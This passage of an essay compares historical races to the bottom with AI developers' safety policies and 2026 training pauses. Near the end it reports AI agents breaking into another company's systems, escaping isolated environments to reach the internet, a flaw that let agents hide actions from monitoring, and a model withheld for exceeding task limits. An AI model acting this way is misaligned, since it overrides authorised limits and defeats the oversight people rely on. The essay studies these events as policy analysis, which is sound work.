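A response of 0.7 also implies that the race ends. Suppose some change would lead every country to cut its rate by one point if the others stood still. Each then responds to the others' cuts, then to their responses, and so on. The total cut is:

1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + … = 1/(1 − 0.7) ≈ 3.3 percentage points

Competition more than triples the original cut but does not drive the rate to zero. If countries fully matched each other's cuts, the total cut would have no such limit.

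Average corporate tax rates have levelled off in recent years. Corporate tax revenue in rich countries is higher as a share of national income than in 1980, because governments removed exemptions as they cut rates and because company profits grew. Governments therefore gave up less than the fall in headline rates suggests.

In October 2021, 136 countries and territories agreed on a minimum corporate tax rate of 15 per cent for multinational groups with at least €750 million in annual revenue. If a subsidiary pays less than that, the parent company's home country can collect the difference, and if the home country doesn't, other countries where the group operates can. Because a tax haven that stays out loses revenue to other countries without saving the company any tax, this design is more reliable than asking governments not to undercut each other.

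The European Union, Britain, Japan and others put the minimum tax into law, but the United States did not. President Trump declared in January 2025 that the agreement had no force in the United States, and Congress considered extra taxes on investors from countries that applied it to American companies. In January 2026, the countries behind the agreement accepted an exemption for groups with American parent companies, though these groups still have to pay any minimum tax that a country charges on profits made there. The agreement has therefore restored a lower limit on tax rates, but the limit has a large exemption and is far below the rates of 1980.

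### Company charters in the United States

An American company can choose which state's law governs the relations between its managers and shareholders, even if it does no business in that state. About two thirds of the 500 largest companies have chosen Delaware, which gets a large part of its revenue from their fees.

Managers in effect choose the state where their company incorporates, so a state that wants incorporation fees has a reason to favour managers over shareholders. In *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974), William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, charged Delaware with leading a "race for the bottom" and called for federal minimum standards.

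The law professor Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors could protect themselves. If Delaware let managers exploit shareholders, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. These companies would find it harder to raise money, and a buyer could take them over cheaply and replace the managers. States would therefore compete to offer laws that investors liked.

Roberta Romano's *Law as a Product* (1985) supported Winter with evidence that share prices tended to rise when companies moved to another state. This counts against Cary, but many companies moved just before a series of acquisitions or other major changes, so investors may have been reacting to those plans.

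Winter's argument is weakest on takeovers. It relied on them to discipline managers, but in the 1980s many states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen found in *Firms' Decisions Where to Incorporate* (2003) that states with more such laws were better at attracting and keeping companies. States therefore seem to have had a reason to please managers, at least on this issue.

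Both sides assumed that states were competing to attract companies. Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar disputed this in *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law* (2002). They found that states other than Delaware stood to earn little from attracting companies and made no serious attempt to do so, which left Delaware with little competition. In other cases too, people can debate the effects of competition for decades before anyone checks that it is taking place.

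Delaware has faced stronger competition since 2024, when one of its judges cancelled Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla and the company moved its legal home to Texas. In March 2025 Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with a controlling owner. Two months later, Texas allowed listed companies to stop small shareholders from suing on the company's behalf. This looks much more like the race Cary described, although it involves only a few states so far. Standards are still far from the lowest possible, because shareholders can sue over many abuses and federal law sets some minimum rules. Congress added to those rules in 2002, after the accounting fraud at Enron.

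### Ranking posts by engagement

Social media companies use software to decide which posts each person sees. The software predicts engagement, such as comments, shares and viewing time, as a proxy for what people find worthwhile.

In January 2018, Facebook gave more weight to comments and shares, saying that this would bring friends and family closer together. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal published in 2021, the company had also been worried that people were commenting and posting less. Facebook's researchers warned that the change rewarded outrage, and European political parties told the company that the change had pushed them towards more negative messages.

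*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such a proxy works. It compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for users in early 2023 with those they would have seen in chronological order. Anger appeared in 62 per cent of the political posts the algorithm chose and 52 per cent of those in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the algorithm's political posts to the chronological ones.

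It is harder to show that competition caused this. After TikTok succeeded with an endless feed of short videos, Instagram copied it with Reels in 2020, and YouTube soon followed with Shorts. But a company funded by advertising would want people to stay longer even if it had no rivals, and nobody has found a comparison like the one in Chile, where the number of rivals varied from place to place.

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment during the 2020 American election that switched some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, and those on Instagram appear to have spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. If one company gave up engagement ranking while its rivals kept it, it would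 therefore probably lose users' attention to them. It is less clear whether its users would be better off, because the chronological feeds contained more material from untrustworthy sources and did not make people less polarised.

Some repairs reduce use of a platform much less. Facebook once counted an angry-face reaction as worth five likes. It cut the weight to zero in 2020, and people then saw less misinformation while using the site as much as before, according to documents that the Washington Post reported. Since 2023, European law has also required the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. These changes limit engagement ranking somewhat, but it remains the normal way to run a feed.

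### Muskets in New Zealand

Clarke cites the colonisation of New Zealand as a precedent for a society losing control of its future through individually sensible choices. He argues that each Māori tribe gained by trading with the British for guns and tools, because tribes without guns were devastated in the Musket Wars. But the trade helped settlers gain land and power at the expense of the tribes as a whole.

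Historians broadly support Clarke's account of guns. Hongi Hika, a leader of the northern Ngāpuhi, returned from a voyage to England and Sydney in 1821 with several hundred muskets. He then led large expeditions against tribes to the south that had few or none. Other tribes hurried to trade flax and potatoes for their own guns. A common estimate is that about 20,000 people died between the late 1810s and the 1830s, though the records are poor.

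The wars had other causes besides muskets. Angela Ballara argues in *Taua* (2003) that they grew out of existing disputes and customary duties of revenge, which would have led to fighting anyway. In *Making Peoples* (1996), James Belich attributes much of the warfare to the potato, which could feed warriors on long expeditions. A few muskets were also of limited use. Ngāpuhi had some when they lost a major battle at Moremonui in about 1807.

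Even so, this is a clear example of rivals arming because they feared each other, and it happened far faster than most selection among firms. Restraint did fall to its lowest level, since by the 1830s almost every tribe that could get muskets had them. No tribe could safely give them up, but the great expeditions died down once their targets could shoot back, and the tribes had given up a great deal for weapons that no longer gave any of them much of an advantage.

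The link from muskets to the loss of land is much weaker. Clarke notes that the British bought over 30 per cent of New Zealand in 1848 at an unreasonable price. This matches the Crown's purchase of a large part of the South Island from the Ngāi Tahu tribe for £2,000. The Crown paid in money, not guns, about a decade after the main wars had ended, and then failed to set aside the land it had promised to leave the tribe. Broken promises by a stronger buyer explain that loss better than competition between tribes does.

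## Cases in which rivals held back

American states compete for factories as well as for company charters. When Congress took over much of the control of air pollution in 1970, a common justification was that states would otherwise tolerate dirty air to attract industry. It is less clear now than it seemed then that states ever did this. In some far more dangerous contests, rivals have held back for decades. Anyone who expects coordination on AI to fail has to explain what those rivals had that the users of AI lack.

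### Environmental standards

The law professor Richard Revesz attacked the reasoning behind the 1970 law in *Rehabilitating Interstate Competition* (1992). A state that admits a dirty factory gains jobs and taxes, but its own residents breathe the smoke, so it has a reason to stop once another factory would do them more harm than good. On this view, states sell the right to build on their land, and competition between them is no worse than competition between shops. Revesz added that if the federal government set pollution standards, states could still compete for factories in other ways, such as by cutting taxes. In *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, he accepted a different argument for federal rules, that pollution crosses state borders. A state has little reason to count the harm to people downwind, just as a lender has little reason to count the harm to applicants it wrongly rejects.

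Kirsten Engel replied in 1997 that this argument had little empirical basis. Her survey of state officials suggested that fear of losing industry influenced some states' standards, even though other research had found that standards hardly affected where firms built. If so, those states lowered their standards to avoid losses that mostly would not have happened. On the other side, the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, claims from federal data that air quality was improving rapidly before 1970, especially in cities. A switch from coal to cleaner fuels could explain that improvement even if no state had strict standards.

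Competition can also raise standards. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect. California set strict limits on car exhaust, and carmakers met them because the market was too large to give up. Once they had designed cleaner cars, they had less reason to resist the same limits elsewhere, and some reason to welcome them if their competitors were less prepared.

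Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, looked for a wider effect in what each state's industry spent on reducing pollution between 1977 and 1994, and found that California played a minor role at best. This doesn't contradict Vogel's account of cars, because California can refuse to register a dirty car but can't easily keep out a chair made in a dirty factory. The California effect should therefore be strongest for rules about what a firm sells in a large market, such as a rule about how lenders may make decisions about the state's own residents.

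### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in fridges and spray cans, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States and a few other countries soon banned most CFC sprays, but other uses kept growing. In May 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the mid-1970s. Two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They later agreed to a nearly complete ban, and every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty.

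The ozone hole alarmed the public, but scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused it when diplomats signed the Montreal Protocol. The low cost of acting probably mattered at least as much as the alarm. In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of about $1.4 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, even if no other country took part. On those figures, the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma. DuPont, the largest producer, publicly supported international limits from 1986. It earned only about 2 per cent of its revenue from CFCs and was well placed to sell the substitutes.

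Poorer countries had more to lose from giving up CFCs, because they wanted cheap refrigeration. The Montreal Protocol gave them ten extra years and, from 1990, money to pay for the change. It also barred members from trading CFCs with non-members, so each country that joined gave the others a stronger reason to join. Suppose a country saves $100 million a year by staying out but would lose $300 million a year in trade if all its partners were members. If the loss grows in proportion to membership, the country does better by joining once members account for more than a third of its trade.

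At least one large breach of the CFC ban has occurred. Emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, began to rise after 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Scientists published the discovery in 2018, and measuring stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again. The breach took about six years to find, and scientists could find it because CFCs spread through the atmosphere. Distant stations could not detect a bank letting software decide on its loans, because this releases nothing they could measure.

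### Nuclear weapons

Four countries had nuclear weapons in March 1963, when US President John F. Kennedy told reporters that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have them in the 1970s (transcript, The American Presidency Project). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) counts nine today.

Carl Robichaud, in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, traces Kennedy's forecast to a secret study that expected eight more nuclear states by 1973. Kennedy also had a reason to stress the worst case, because he was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests. Of those eight states, only China and Israel had the bomb by 1973, though India and South Africa built it later. Bleek, in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Of these, 17 launched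 one and ten acquired usable weapons, though South Africa has since dismantled its own.

Robichaud thinks most countries considered building nuclear weapons and decided against it, and that outside pressure influenced their decisions. The United States and the Soviet Union protected allies that went without the bomb, which made restraint easier. After India's test in 1974, countries that exported nuclear equipment tightened their controls. Sanctions and the threat of air strikes also made cheating riskier. He gives perhaps the most weight to a norm that treats seeking the bomb as illegitimate.

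Inspection played a smaller role than people often assume. Under the basic agreement, inspectors check the sites and materials a government declares, and Robichaud writes that a patient cheater would probably succeed. Allison and Herzog (2025) describe another race, between technologies that help states build nuclear weapons and technologies that help others detect them.

The nuclear powers were much better at restraining others than themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union together built tens of thousands of warheads, although treaties limited their long-range weapons for most of the period after 1972. The last of these treaties, New START, allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). The pandemic halted the inspections in 2020, and Russia's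 invasion of Ukraine disrupted them further. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor.

SIPRI estimates that the world has 12,187 nuclear warheads and expects that number to start rising after a long decline. China has about 620 and is adding them faster than any other country. In November 2026, the presidents of the United States, China and Russia agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps towards limits. President Trump said the same day that China, when asked to stop building, asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, which he said would be hard. The United States and China might both prefer a limit to a race and still fail to agree on what each should give up.

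Although the treaty has ended, the United States and Russia still carry out several measures from the Cold War to reduce the risk of an accidental war, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people, many of them in a nominally civilian organisation. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. President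 Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

A leading party to the ban cheated for almost two decades and faced few consequences. Under the usual theory of repeated games, that should have destroyed the agreement. But the United States did not restart its own programme when it discovered the cheating, and most countries have never tried to build one.

The most likely explanation is that the rivals gave up little by holding back. President Richard Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before there was a treaty, partly because germs are slow and unpredictable on a battlefield and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet lead never became an advantage that others had to match. An agreement can survive a lot of secret cheating when cheaters gain so little from it, whereas a company that delegates a profitable decision to AI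 benefits every month.

### Aviation

Airlines compete fiercely on price, and automation could save them money. In *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), Will Hunt asked whether these pressures would push AI into aircraft before it was safe. According to Gupta's *Research summary* (2020), Hunt interviewed people in the industry and found that companies used AI for tasks such as planning routes and predicting repairs, but had not given it control of the aircraft. He saw little evidence that competition would override safety.

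Part of the reason is that a crash frightens passengers away from every airline. When Airbus ran an advertisement implying that its planes were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected so strongly that Airbus withdrew it. This shared interest would not by itself stop one company from cutting corners, since its rivals would bear part of the damage. But regulators can refuse to certify an aircraft. People who work in American aviation can also report mistakes anonymously and without punishment, according to the University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025). The same article puts a passenger's risk of dying on a US airline at less than 1 in 98 million.

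Gupta presents the public anger over Boeing's 737 MAX as a warning to other manufacturers, but the case also shows that competition can still lower aviation standards. Boeing rushed the aircraft's development after Airbus launched a more efficient rival, and it wanted to spare airlines the expense of retraining pilots in simulators. New software could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and the pilots' manuals did not describe it. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. American regulators, who had let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification, grounded the plane for 20 months. The affair cost Boeing more than $20 billion, far more than caution would have, but its managers did not see that in time.

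### Self-driving cars

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think most AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies. They accept that races to the bottom have been extremely common, for instance in American mining, meatpacking and early aviation. They argue that such races happen when companies can make others bear the consequences of poor safety, and end when regulation makes the companies bear them. Their main example from AI is self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and now leads, while Uber and Cruise took more risks and have dropped out.

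Uber and General Motors both gave up their robotaxi programs after serious accidents. In March 2018, an experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off while Uber's software was driving, and they criticised the company's safety culture. Arizona stopped the tests, and in December 2020 Uber handed its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora, along with an investment of $400 million. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion.

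Waymo was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week by early 2026. Its own researchers, Kusano and colleagues, reported in 2025 that in 56.7 million miles its cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. But in December 2025 the company recalled its software because cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. The same month, a power cut darkened traffic signals across a third of San Francisco. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* describes how some Waymo cars stopped at junctions because they were asking people for confirmation faster than the staff could reply. This problem comes from caution, and it grows with the size of the fleet.

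Whether safety decided who won is less certain. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, had no comparable scandal but closed in 2022 because its owners stopped funding it. Tesla, which critics often accuse of testing software on its customers, launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. Waymo's owner, Alphabet, could afford many years of losses, so Waymo's caution may have depended on money that smaller companies lacked. Cruise is the clearest case, but a regulator with the power to revoke permits was responsible for much of the outcome, as Narayanan and Kapoor recognise.

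They also accept that social media turned out differently, because people can't trace polarisation to a feed as easily as they can usually trace a car crash to the car. They exclude military AI from their argument.

### What the cases have in common

The table compares these cases with those in which standards fell or may have fallen. The entries are rough judgements, and "private cost" means what a party loses by holding back, not counting any penalty for cheating.

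| Case and result | Number of actors | Ease of verification | Private cost of restraint | Visibility of harm | Power to exclude cheaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs: held | Few producers, nearly 200 states | Fair; air samples reveal large breaches | Low once substitutes existed | High | High; trade ban |
| Spread of nuclear weapons: mostly held | About 30 interested states | Fair | High for threatened states, lower for protected ones | High | Fairly high; control of materials, sanctions |
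| American and Russian arsenals: held in part, now lapsed | 2, with China now a third | Good while inspections lasted | Moderate | High | Low |
| Biological weapons: mostly held | Nearly all states | Poor | Low | Low until a leak or an attack | Low |
| Airliner safety: held, with lapses | Few makers, many airlines | Good | Often negative | High | High; certification |
| Self-driving cars: mostly held | A few firms | Fair | Negative for Uber and Cruise | High | High; permits |
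| State pollution standards: disputed | 50 | Good | Usually small | Moderate | High for products, low for factories |
| Vehicle emissions tests: fell | 2 or more firms in a local market | Fair | High; drivers go elsewhere | Low | Moderate; licences |
| Credit ratings: disputed | 3 main agencies | Poor for years | Moderate | Low until defaults | Moderate |
| Corporate tax: fell, then levelled off | Over 100 states | Good for headline rates | Moderate | Low | Low until the minimum tax |
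| Company charters: disputed | 50 states, few of them trying | Good | High for Delaware | Low | Low |
| Engagement ranking: fell | A few large platforms | Poor from outside | High; users' attention | Low and disputed | Low |
| Muskets in New Zealand: fell | Dozens of tribes | Poor | Very high | High | None |
| AI proxy drift in business | A few developers, millions of users | Poor | Mixed; often positive when outsiders bear the harm | Mostly low | Moderate; licences to sell |
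| AI proxy drift in armed forces | A few leading states | Very poor | Possibly very high | Low until a disaster | Low |

The number of rivals predicts whether they will hold back less well than one might expect. Competition between just two testing firms lowered standards in Chile, while nearly 200 states gave up CFCs. Verification isn't enough either, since countries undercut each other's tax rates even though anyone can look them up. In most of the cases where rivals held back, restraint required little sacrifice or someone could penalize cheating heavily. The main exception is the American and Russian arsenals, where each side could respond to a breach by building more weapons, and inspections gave it time to do so.

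Commercial proxy drift looks more like the emissions testing case than the CFC case. As with the lender, rivals can't easily check who really makes a decision, and caution often costs a firm money when outsiders bear the harm. That harm is mostly hard to see, but in uses closer to transport it would be public, and rivals would be much more likely to hold back.

The entry on excluding cheaters is the most open to dispute. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that AI has no counterpart to plutonium or enriched uranium. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have moved them to China in large numbers, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and anyone can copy a trained model. They also point out that a first nuclear weapon changes a country's position at once, while AI becomes useful gradually. A treaty can therefore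 set its limit at the first bomb, but there is no obvious threshold between delegating 40 per cent of decisions and delegating 60 per cent.

This objection is strong against copying the nuclear regime but much weaker against rules on particular uses, which Horowitz and Kahn themselves recommend. A state can withdraw a bank's licence without controlling any chips, just as California withdrew Cruise's permits. Armies need no such licence, which is one reason the military row looks worse. The closest match to military AI in the table is the musket, though only a few states lead in the field and they have more time to negotiate than the tribes did.

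The payoffs that rivals face can change. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban made it more expensive for countries to stay outside the treaty, and early aviation was a race to the bottom on safety before regulators began to license aircraft. Someone who expects competition to prevent coordination can reply that such changes took years or decades and usually followed visible harm.

### The cases nobody can study

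Historians can examine only the contests that civilisation survived. In a hypothetical group of ten civilisations, each faces one contest over a technology that could destroy it. Five hold back. The other five fail to, and four of those are destroyed. Historians looking across the six that remain would find that rivals had held back in five cases out of six, or 83 per cent, when the true rate was 50 per cent.

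Survivorship bias matters most for nuclear weapons, because a nuclear war could have left nobody to study it. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is therefore weaker evidence of reliable restraint than it seems. Near misses give some idea of the danger, because survivors can count them. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and another officer talked him out of it. Survivorship bias hardly affects the evidence on car testing or tax, because no failure there could have killed everyone who might study it.

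Another reason slow proxy drift would be missing from the record is that no researcher would have thought to study a fallen standard if nobody had recognised the harm. The table therefore probably contains too many cases with visible harm. It may also contain too few successes, because people who quietly decide against a dangerous technology leave little for historians to find. Nobody knows which omission is larger, so the share of cases that held is a poor guide to the odds for AI.

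## What AI developers did when caution was costly

AI developers have also had to choose between caution and keeping up with rivals. If competition makes caution hard to sustain, we would expect developers to weaken their safety rules when they think rivals will ignore safety, and to fall behind when they stop to fix a problem. OpenAI and Anthropic did take rivals into account in their safety policies. But after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training its best models, and Anthropic paused some of its own work.

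### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm. A model that reaches the High level of a dangerous capability, such as hacking, needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development. The version of April 2025 lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to "rigorously confirm" that this had happened, and could then make the change only on these conditions:

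- It "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges it.
- OpenAI keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support this claim.

In the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote more bluntly that "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that this drew criticism.

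The last condition slows a race to the bottom but doesn't rule one out. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 80 and a rival at 50. OpenAI could drop to 51. A rival with the same clause could not use it to go below 50, because its safeguards would already be weaker than OpenAI's. But a rival without the clause could drop to 20, and OpenAI could then drop to 21.

The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but it becomes easier to meet as rivals get worse. If a criminal can already get the same help from a careless competitor, OpenAI's refusal protects fewer people, so ending that refusal adds less to the overall risk.

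Anthropic's change went further. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original 2023 policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that pledge. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic still recommends strict standards for the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

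An appendix lists the situations in which Anthropic will still delay its models. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That commitment holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

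Neither commitment applies when Anthropic is level with a careless rival, which is when caution would collapse according to the argument from competition. The promise to match careful rivals suits a stag hunt, where each side holds back if it trusts the others to do the same. But the promise requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive developer could release Anthropic from it. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

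Anthropic's decision to give up the pledge is the best evidence from developers' conduct that competition weakens caution. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it acted before any rival had overtaken it by being careless. It gave up the pledge less than two and a half years after the first version of the policy.

The old pledge was weaker than it looked, though. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone who pushed for it, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. It also acknowledges that Anthropic had given the impression of binding itself. Anthropic kept some duties that don't depend on rivals, such as publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. A company can weaken a promise without behaving any worse, so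 what developers did when a danger appeared is a better test.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume.

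It also paused some reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. The table shows the extent of each pause. The August details come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). The September details come from a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and the Anthropic details come from Anthropic's post of 31 August.

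| Developer | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August; some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL training, and cyber evaluations with outside parties | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October |

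OpenAI stopped in August with no sign that its main rival, Anthropic, would do the same. On 14 August, Anthropic had said that its most capable models needed no pause as long as the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI is unlikely to have stopped if it was convinced that it would lose its place by stopping alone. Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading developer had previously slowed the release of one of its own models because of its hacking ability.

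OpenAI was also keeping a promise. By early August, it had evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that OpenAI's rules call for halting development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In September, OpenAI wrote that it would respond to unacceptable risks by slowing or stopping work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. Unlike the clause from 2025, that statement has no exception for careless rivals.

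It is harder to say how much the company gave up. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring needs about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing used to investigate the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. Smaller training runs and work on products continued throughout.

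The pause probably also saved OpenAI some losses. The company has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and stricter laws. If those losses were likely enough, the pause was in OpenAI's own interest. In that case, it shows that OpenAI could recognise its own interest in time, which Boeing's managers failed to do with the 737 MAX. It doesn't show that OpenAI would hold back when only outsiders stood to suffer.

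The August pause barely interrupted sales, because the large run that OpenAI had held back was for later versions of Astra. The company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting that run. It was the product of OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 specialised chips, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most mental work.)

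The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from their isolated environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws it found, cut the models off from the internet and resumed training on 1 October, though it did not announce this until 23 October.

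Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI resumed training because its systems were safe or because it was unwilling to wait any longer. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that an earlier review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

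### The model OpenAI didn't release

In late September, OpenAI also cancelled its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not meet the company's requirements for staying within the limits of a task, getting authorisation for its actions and communicating with the user, according to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*.

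OpenAI's decision to shelve a finished model is in some ways stronger evidence of restraint than the pauses in training, because OpenAI gave up sales that were only weeks away rather than delaying a product customers had never seen. But businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI may have lost fewer sales than it seems.

OpenAI also had other models to sell. In October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, which also meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, at half the price of its predecessor. OpenAI says Terra equals GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token (the unit of text by which developers charge). GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, 75 days after the original Astra, and was 20 per cent cheaper. A developer under strong competitive pressure might well behave like this, holding back one flawed model while releasing others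 as fast as it can.

Some restraint has nevertheless continued after the emergency. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened the new models' default limits on risky security work and accepts that they are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security tasks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the release, says the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and requires safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. The company acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

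### Whether OpenAI lost ground

OpenAI does not seem to have suffered badly for any of this. In November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It had put off its stock market listing until the following year, while Anthropic's was only days away. The pauses may have contributed to that delay, but many other things may have too.

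The evidence on OpenAI's technical rank is mixed. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beats Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of long professional tasks at a fraction of the cost, but it ran that comparison itself. On a test of scientific coding, GPT-6.1 Terra, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, came within five points of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Revenue and user numbers would be a poor measure of the effect of such short pauses, even if we had them for each week. Customers pay for models that are already on sale, so a break in training affects sales only if it delays a later release or makes it worse. That effect would then be hard to separate from the effects of other changes, including the large price cuts.

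OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, or about 7 per cent of a year. They would have put OpenAI 25 days behind a rival that was improving at the same speed and did not pause. But Anthropic paused part of its own training for several weeks, so OpenAI may have lost almost no ground to it, even though the two companies had not agreed to pause together.

A six-month pause would be much harder for a developer to accept. A leader six months ahead, as in Gan's model, could lose most or all of its advantage by stopping alone for that long, and nobody has tried it. The evidence from 2026 counts against the claim that competition rules out any pause, but we can infer little from it about whether a developer would stop for as long as a serious problem required.

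### Attempts to slow down together

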